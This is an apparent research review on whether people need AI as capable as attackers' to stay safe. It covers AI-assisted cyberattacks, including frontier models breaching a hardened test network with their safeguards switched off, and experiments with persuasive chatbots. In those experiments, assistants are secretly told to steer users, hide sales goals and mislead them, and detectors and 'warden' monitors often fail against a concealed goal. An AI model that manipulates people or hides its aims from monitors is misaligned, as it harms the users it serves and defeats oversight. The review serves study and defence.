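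The contest doesn't prove that attack and defence are equally hard. With only 46 teams, either rate could easily be ten percentage points off. The two rates also measure different things, since a defender who patches one flaw may leave another open. The defenders started with the administrator's password, while the attackers had only an address. The lead authors work for the company whose software ran the agents, and they recommend that defenders adopt tools of this kind.

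The most useful figure for the parity argument is that intruders got into 13 of 46 computers within 15 minutes, although an equally capable model was defending each one. Most of the other computers stayed safe partly because the attackers weren't very good. The most common result was a draw in which neither side captured anything.

### The autumn of 2026

For most of 2026, AI had a more visible effect on defence than on attack. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of patches. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) recounts that on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open-weight models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security companies had designed to test their clients' defences.

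The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. They were faster, more thorough and cheaper than those of human intruders, and could find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were also noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect. The agency thought good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

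This evidence counts against the idea that access to equally capable AI is enough to keep people safe. The victims could have downloaded many of the same models and tools and run them on their own systems before the attackers did, but they had no one to do this and then fix the flaws that turned up.

The NCSC's optimism has limits. The NCSC can judge only the attacks it hears about, and it is more likely to hear about noisy attacks than quiet ones. Attacks that good practice would have stopped still harm victims who don't follow it.

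Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, the commission received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. It received 830 of these in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October.

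The leaks since April affected 260 million people in total, about twice Japan's population, because many people were victims more than once. Banks and phone companies report elsewhere, so the true total may be higher. It is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. Nippon.com's staff write only that many of the breaches probably involved it. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers, so the 830 reports may have come from fewer than 830 attacks. Few of the people affected could have prevented the leaks by having a better AI, since their data was on a retailer's or an airline's computers.

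Much stronger attackers are possible. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no planted way in, and it followed many practices that security agencies recommend. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the company's research systems.

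Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Only in April did Claude Mythos Preview become the first model to complete AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network.

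In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop the public from using them this way. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent patches. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. Results on real software are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra completed 39% of its hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest class.

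Safeguards on frontier models delay attackers for some time. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it cautioned that open-weight models might not match the frontier's latest jumps. Underground markets already sell models with the safeguards removed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

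Zero Energy followed many good practices, yet both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. This can be reconciled with the NCSC's view in November, because the NCSC was describing what criminals were doing with cheap tools, while AISI was testing what the best models could do without restrictions. The NCSC responded to the result with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Good practice is still the best answer to most present attacks, but it may not be enough when criminals have models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra.

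People who notice an intruder can make up for a weak outer defence. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which CISA, an American security agency, broke into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility detected the intruders quickly and cut them off. The government organisation received security alerts but didn't act on them. Two organisations are too few for a general conclusion, but AI that only produced more alerts would have done little for the government organisation.

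### Proving that a class of flaw is absent

Testing finds flaws one at a time, and an attacker may always find one that the tests missed. Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a program can't go wrong in some stated way. A small, well-studied program then checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. The method is old but used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

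In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs use. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the libraries already had automated tests that feed them large numbers of strange inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a memory error, and Claude had to prove it.

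A file of that size contains about 500 million bits, so there are around 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. Testing can try only a tiny fraction of them, but the proof covers them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for people to write or read, but a computer can check them. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. One, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, could make the program write data outside the memory set aside for it.

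Microsoft and Google have each said that memory errors account for about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their largest products. Programmers can also prevent most of these errors in new code without proofs, by writing it in a language that rules them out. Google did this for much of the new code in Android, its phone operating system, and reported that the share of Android's flaws involving memory fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

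Removing a whole class of software flaw protects even people without AI, however strong the attacker's model is. Of all the defences against software flaws, this one depends least on ordinary people having AI as capable as the attacker's.

The proofs so far have important gaps:

- They cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip that few phones or home computers use, so someone would have to repeat the work for the more common types.
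- They apply to the parts of a library that the test programs use, running one task at a time, and a new version of the library needs a new proof.
- A program without memory errors can still give a stranger access because of faulty logic or a stolen password.

The last gap is the hardest to close, because someone has to specify exactly what a program should and shouldn't do before anyone can prove that it complies. This is easy enough for a compression program. Claude also proved that the part of Linux that handles one common compression format follows the published standard. No such standard exists for a school's records system, or for the many ways its staff might misuse it.

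### Schools, hospitals and small firms

Supporters of wider access to AI can fairly object that shared defences mainly help organisations that already take security seriously. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls the rest "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and usually spend money on security only after an attack. The paper quotes a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

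The survey may slightly overstate the problem, because a small firm whose laptops update themselves may have no written policy. But the basic claim is believable. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft published a patch that would have protected most of their computers. The NCSC, in *Cyber chief*, still blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed in late 2026.

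Their neglect was partly rational while attackers' limited time protected them, but cheap AI removes that protection. *Uplifted Attackers* adds that police have caught some criminals by recognising their habits, such as how they write attacks. This may become harder because model-written attacks carry fewer traces of a particular person.

Automatic updates are the easiest solution because they require no skill from the user, and the earlier calculation suggests that installing them daily removes nearly all of the exposure after a patch is released. They don't help devices whose makers have stopped supporting them, and hospitals often can't update a scanner until its maker has approved the change. Faulty updates can also cause widespread failures, as in July 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Makers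 can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small share of machines first, though this leaves the rest exposed for a little longer.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help with unsupported devices and careless design. *Uplifted Attackers* notes that companies that leak customers' data are rarely liable for the customers' losses, so they have too little reason to prevent leaks. The European Union has started to change the incentives. Its Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires makers of connected products to supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules letting people claim compensation when defective software injures them or destroys their data.

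Only individuals can bring these claims, so a school can't, and leaked data falls under separate privacy law. Both laws exempt free software that people write outside any business, since volunteers might otherwise stop writing it. Liability would also be a poor way to improve a hospital's own practices if the hospital paid the damages from its budget for treating patients.

Managed services, in which a specialist company runs an organisation's computers or monitors them for intruders, come closest to giving a small firm the security of a large one. The drawback is that many customers then depend on the same company. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. If they all move to one provider with a 1% chance of a breach that reaches every customer, the expected number of firms breached that year falls from 50 to 10, but a breach at the provider would hit all 1,000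 at once.

This has already happened. In 2021 criminals attacked a Kaseya product that such providers use and reached as many as 1,500 businesses. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen password to get into PowerSchool, which keeps records for thousands of schools, and claimed to have taken data on more than 60 million students. Japanese news coverage in December 2026, such as *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), points to the same weakness. Providers with so many customers should be among the first to get frontier AI for defence, and the law should hold them to a higher standard than the firms they serve.

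The remaining option is for these organisations to have capable AI of their own. Price is no longer the main obstacle. A school that could legally use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to test its own network might pay about what AISI did, $168 for a typical run. But the model would only produce a list of problems. Somebody would have to decide which to fix first, whether a fix might stop the payroll from running, and who would be responsible if it did. David Chismon of the NCSC made this point in September, according to Martin, saying that attackers can let AI act freely and accept its mistakes, while defenders have to keep things working. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* quotes experts in Japan who similarly blamed slow decisions inside organisations for letting damage spread.

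AI that could safely make the repairs itself would change this. Agents in the 2025 contests often failed to repair systems safely, although they used a much older model and had only 15 minutes. If newer agents can patch a system without breaking it, giving them to hospitals and schools could do more good than any further improvement in finding flaws.

The defender's model doesn't always need to match the attacker's. An open-weight model would often be enough against the attacks that the NCSC described in November, because it could find the same forgotten passwords and unprotected connections first. It might not be enough against an attacker with GPT-6.2 Astra, since that model worked out new techniques to get through Zero Energy. Each hospital's network is unique, and no software maker will ever test it as a whole, so the hospital or the company that looks after its network would need AI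 about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, but the patients would not.

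## Whether stronger AI persuades more, and whether people notice

Software patches don't protect people from persuasive AI, because it influences people rather than their devices. Whether people need equally capable AI for protection depends on whether more capable models persuade better and whether they can protect themselves unaided. If more capable models don't persuade better, a powerful actor gains little persuasive advantage from having the best one.

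### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments so far on what makes a model persuasive. The researchers used 19 models and collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who held text conversations about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

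Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then train it further to hold conversations and behave as they want. The biggest models usually also get the most careful later training, so it's hard to tell from a simple comparison whether size or later training makes a model more persuasive. To separate the two, the researchers gave open-weight models of very different sizes the same later training. Among these models, using ten times as much computing in the first stage moved opinions by an additional 1.8 points. Among models that kept their developers' own later training, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger.

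| What the researchers changed | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing in the first stage of training (all models) | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

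The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The training for persuasion worked by selecting replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the copy picked one. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made almost no difference.

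Personal information helped surprisingly little. The researchers tried three ways of using it, and none added more than a point. In a smaller experiment with 407 people, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that an assistant with a neutral tone became less persuasive when it explained things in terms of the person's job or hobbies. Other studies have found that personalisation helps, so the question is still open.

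The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling another model to make things up did not have that effect. A more likely explanation, given in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, is that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones.

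*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) puts more weight on general capability. Its two experiments tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. An earlier study with an older model found no such advantage over human messages, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to recent gains in capability.

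Their second experiment fits that explanation less well. GPT-5 moved about 20% of people when told simply to persuade, but only 11% when told to rely on information, the instruction that worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The gap between the two instructions is wider than the gap between the most and least persuasive of the four models they compared (19% and 12%), so how somebody uses a model can evidently matter as much as which model they use.

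### AI against champion debaters

Campaigns and companies can also hire professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such professionals with frontier models in 18,978 text conversations. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

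| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also raised more money. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

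Most of AI's lead in changing opinions seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A cheap model can also write quickly, so it may have much of the same advantage, but the experiment didn't test one.

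These frontier models moved opinions by about 13 points, not much more than GPT-4o did in spring 2025. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed, but persuasiveness does not seem to have grown as fast as skill at hacking or mathematics. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or any equally new model, so they would not show a more recent jump in persuasiveness.

### If small models persuade as well as large ones

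Training for persuasion raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If this holds generally, restricting frontier models will do little to keep persuasive AI away from swindlers and propagandists. It would also weaken the case that people need comparably capable AI, because a persuader's strength wouldn't come from having a better model.

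The small model wrote the replies, but the copy of GPT-4o chose among them, so someone with only a laptop could not have reproduced the setup. Small models can also be trained to persuade in other ways. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small model learned from explanations of why some tweets persuade better than others, and then produced more persuasive text than models like GPT-4.

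A powerful actor has data about what changes people's minds that a private person lacks. It is expensive for a researcher to collect tens of thousands of conversations and measure people's opinions before and after, but a company whose chatbot talks to millions of customers can see which replies end in a sale. Under AISI's rules, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not publish most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

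Powerful actors also reach more people. If one organisation's model is half as persuasive as another's but holds ten times as many conversations, its total effect is five times as large. Giving everyone the same model doesn't change their reach or their data.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out another problem with relying on equal access. If rival campaigns all use the same few models, the companies that supply them can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Wide access to cheap persuasion could still help a small charity compete with a rich one, but it does nothing to protect the people being persuaded.

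### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied whether shoppers notice when a chatbot steers them. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The site randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nothing influenced them.

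| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

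Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Accuracy was low mostly because people didn't suspect anything. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding it, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named. Labels and a warning doubled accuracy but barely changed what people chose. The share choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

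The chatbots' most effective techniques were raising doubts about the unsponsored books and describing them briefly and flatly. Shoppers would find this hard to spot, because they never see the description an honest assistant would have written. But hiding the intent cut the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points.

Salvi and colleagues used five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, and found no significant differences between them. This agrees with the evidence that persuasion doesn't require the best model. But only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

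Participants lost little. In every condition, similar shares of them kept their book instead of taking a $1 bonus, and learning about the persuasion lowered that share by only about five percentage points. Someone choosing a loan has more to lose but also more reason to check.

All the chatbot users were dealing with a very capable model, but it acted on the shop's behalf. An equally capable model can help a shopper only if it acts for the shopper, which is the idea behind agents that bargain for people.

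### An adviser that is always wrong

People who don't notice persuasion in one conversation might still learn over several that an assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability that have known answers. Each participant had five short conversations with an adviser. In the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time, or a mixture. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded them.

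| Fifth question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure of, and right about | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad adviser when they found out the right answers straight away. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference to their trust (the gap in the last row could be chance). People rarely get such quick feedback outside an experiment. Someone who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out for 30 years, and most political arguments never get settled.

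Even people who realised that the adviser was often wrong thought it about as likely to be making mistakes as to be misleading them on purpose, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. Knowing that an adviser was an AI didn't protect people. In a later experiment, 94% of those who talked to an AI guessed that it was one, yet AI advisers won people over in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers.

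People had some defence when they already held a firm view. On questions where participants had felt sure of their answers and received no corrections, the adviser won 81% of earlier disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The experiments also made people more dependent on the adviser than they usually would be, because the researchers told them not to look anything up, and a search engine would have helped with many of the questions. The participants in the experiments shown in the table were all psychology students.

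Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relation in conversations between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Yazan and colleagues had an assistant argue against expert advice about a fictional flood barrier, and most people who had first accepted the experts' budget changed their minds. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had less confidence in the assistant's competence, but followed it more.

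### What happens outside a paid experiment

All these experiments recruited volunteers, mostly for pay, and kept their attention for some minutes. The political conversations typically lasted between nine and 14 minutes, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to argue about policy with an AI for that long. In December 2025 AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using AI to persuade people maliciously on a large scale. By 2026, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI for two-way text conversations.

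The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. Fading protects voters if the conversation takes place long before the election, but it doesn't help someone who has already sent money to a scammer.

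A change of opinion also doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which people were asked to sign real British petitions and donate money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite that work as evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act.

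Studies of single conversations may understate the danger from an assistant that people use every day. Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser's success rate was 74% in first conversations and 90% after it had been right four times in a row, while human advisers barely improved with the same record. An assistant that has given good advice for months could therefore be especially persuasive when its owner wants it to mislead.

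## Detecting and resisting AI persuasion

If people seldom notice that an AI is steering them, a second AI could watch the conversation and warn them. The parity argument implies that the second AI would have to be about as capable as the first. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people. Each made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, after discussing them with an AI adviser. In two of the conversations, the adviser had secret instructions to steer them towards a worse choice. Some participants had a "warden", an AI that read the conversation and could send them private advice but couldn't block anything.

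The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was clear in three of the four decisions, but in the hiring decision it was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also ran thousands of simulations in which AI models played the people. Wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even wardens much less capable than the manipulator cut it by an average of 21.2 percentage points. The simulated people gave in about half as often as the real ones, so they may not represent real people well, but the simulations and the tests with real people both suggest that a protective AI doesn't have to match the persuader. This is plausible because noticing pressure is easier than applying it well. For example, a car buyer's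 friend can point out that the buyer doesn't need the extended warranty without being as persuasive as the salesman.

### Three detection tasks

How well a protective AI works depends on what it has to detect. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants on company websites, which can have hidden instructions. In one example, a customer asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is very tight. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When it was instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

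The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday situations. They found out which of two options each model recommended when it had no goal, then made the other option the company's goal. In each message, the customer mentioned being anxious, short of money, poorly informed or without anyone to ask, or else said the opposite. The researchers then set detectors three tasks:

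- **Finding exploitative pressure.** Among all replies, the detector looks for those that push the company's option by using something the customer revealed.
- **Separating it from ordinary selling.** Among replies that push the option, the detector has to tell those that exploit the customer's situation from those that argue from the option's merits.
- **Attribution.** The detector has to tell whether a hidden instruction caused the push. Models sometimes push an option unprompted, as the open-weight ones did in 13.9% of replies.

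The table gives AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen guilty reply a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

| Task | AUROC of small trained detectors |
|---|---|
| Finding exploitative pressure | 94–97% |
| Separating it from ordinary selling | 91% |
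| Attribution, if the assistant has a goal but no order to hide it | 94–95% |
| Attribution, if the assistant has orders to hide its goal | 53–61% |
| The same, after training on more varied instructions | 84% |

The best detector correctly distinguished exploitation from ordinary selling 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply. It was a small language model that could run on a laptop, and the researchers had fine-tuned it on about 5,000 labelled replies. Larger general-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. All the training replies came from open-weight models, but the detector was also right about 85% of the time on replies from commercial GPT and Gemini models.

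For this task, the right examples evidently mattered more than general capability. But the general-purpose models in the comparison were small or mid-sized, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A frontier model given a few examples might do much better.

The detector worked worst for the customers who most needed protection. With the commercial models, it missed 30% of exploitative replies to customers who said money was tight, but only 3% of those to customers who said money was no problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because sympathetic replies also mention the customer's troubles, so they share many words with exploitative ones. Detection also got worse when the training data didn't include the customer's kind of vulnerability.

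Detectors failed at attribution when the assistant was told to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. Two human annotators did little better, judging 56% and 66% of such replies correctly. Training the detectors on a mixture of instructions, including some to hide the goal, raised their AUROC on the commercial models from 53% to 84%. Detectors still reached about 82% on open-weight models when the mixture left out the hiding style used in the test but included two others. Detectors can therefore learn this task, but only if their developers anticipate roughly how companies will hide their goals.

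A customer can reject bad advice without knowing who caused it, but a regulator who wants to fine a company has to prove that the company caused it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants, so that nobody would have to infer those goals from conversations.

### When most alarms are false

A detector that is usually right can still raise mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 83% of manipulative replies and 83% of honest ones, and that 9.1% of replies are manipulative. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag about 76 of the 91 manipulative ones. It would also flag about 155 of the 909 honest ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

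| Share of replies that are manipulative | Correct alarms per 1,000 replies | False alarms per 1,000 replies | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 415 | 85 | 83% |
| 9.1% | 76 | 155 | 33% |
| 1% | 8 | 168 | 5% |

In the middle row, 90% of the detector's alarms would be correct only if it flagged fewer than 1% of honest replies while still catching 83% of manipulative ones.

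The 9.1% is the share of exploitative replies in one of Jiang and colleagues' test sets. Their real detectors did better on that set than the hypothetical one because most honest replies don't promote anything and are easy to recognize as honest. When the detectors were given the customer's message, 63–65% of their alarms were correct, and they caught 63–67% of the exploitative replies. But half the replies in that set came from assistants with a sales goal. If that share is much lower in ordinary life, a smaller share of the alarms will be correct.

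False alarms can do harm. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, the warden also made people less likely to follow honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points. When people were choosing whom to hire, the warden sometimes misclassified a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

The warden prevented about 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulative adviser and spoiled about nine good ones in every 100 with an honest adviser. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than roughly one in five advisers is manipulative. In the experiment, half of the advisers were manipulative.

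However, the harms are often unequal. Losing one's savings is much worse than missing a slightly better fund. Some of the "spoiled" decisions were also sensible compromises, such as when people gave an honest coding assistant a single file instead of a whole folder. A warden should therefore warn readily about large or irreversible decisions and stay quiet about most others.

### What accurate warnings could achieve

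Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested how much people benefit from warnings of manipulation when the warnings are nearly always right. They had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful secret aim, such as nudging people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. About half used DISARM, an interface that labelled manipulative replies as they appeared. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

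People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. They resisted even though DISARM never told them how to respond, but they showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages.

But DISARM's warnings came from a plan that the manipulating AI wrote before each reply, naming its tactic and aim, rather than from detecting manipulation in the conversation. A real manipulator would not share its plan. The researchers also piloted a classifier that saw only the conversation. Its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what good detection could achieve, and current detectors fall well short of that.

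The two annotators agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49, so part of the problem is that people disagree about which tactic a message uses, and a more capable model can't fully solve that. DISARM's classifier also had a harder task than Jiang and colleagues' detectors because it had to identify particular tactics and aims, while theirs answered one yes-or-no question at a time.

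In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) used a real detector, built on an open-weight model, to watch for habits such as flattery and favouring particular brands. In their experiment with 150 people, 71.7% of the AI's manipulative recommendations succeeded without warnings, compared with 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation.

Three other versions, which briefed people beforehand, made them write a response to each warning, or did both, had no clear effect. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Four-fifths of all participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the timely warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at recognising manipulation.

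### Warnings and training that need no detector

DISARM also interrupted every user with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Some of DISARM's benefit may have come from that notice, which did not depend on detecting manipulation.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning about AI persuasion on 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, some of them read a few sentences saying that AI models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning cut the conversation's effect on their attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for added no measurable protection.

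The same few sentences of warning can be used against any model, and people don't need their own AI to benefit from them. The effect was modest in absolute terms, about two points on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled the results. People also read the warning just before the conversation, and many would probably stop reading it if it appeared above every chat window.

A warning has to tell people something useful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support it and to hide that aim. Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they were talking to an AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, the shift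 fell to 6.3 points.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In this experiment, that information made no difference. Requiring companies to disclose their instructions to the AI might work better, but unlike a general warning, this would depend on the persuader's honesty, and swindlers wouldn't comply.

It is therefore surprising that "Sponsored" labels and a warning did so little in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment. If they had halved the chatbot's influence, the share of people choosing sponsored books would have fallen by about 20 percentage points. It fell by six, and the experiment was large enough to make a fall of 20 very unlikely. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

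- Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label told shoppers about the book but didn't help them see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Much of the persuasion consisted of talking down other books, which had no label.
- The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.
- In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI argued against people's existing views, so those who became suspicious could simply keep them. Shoppers had to pick a book and may have known little about most of them.
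- A sponsored book may be as good as any other, so ignoring the label cost little.

Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other. If the third is right, warnings will help least when people are buying something unfamiliar, such as insurance.

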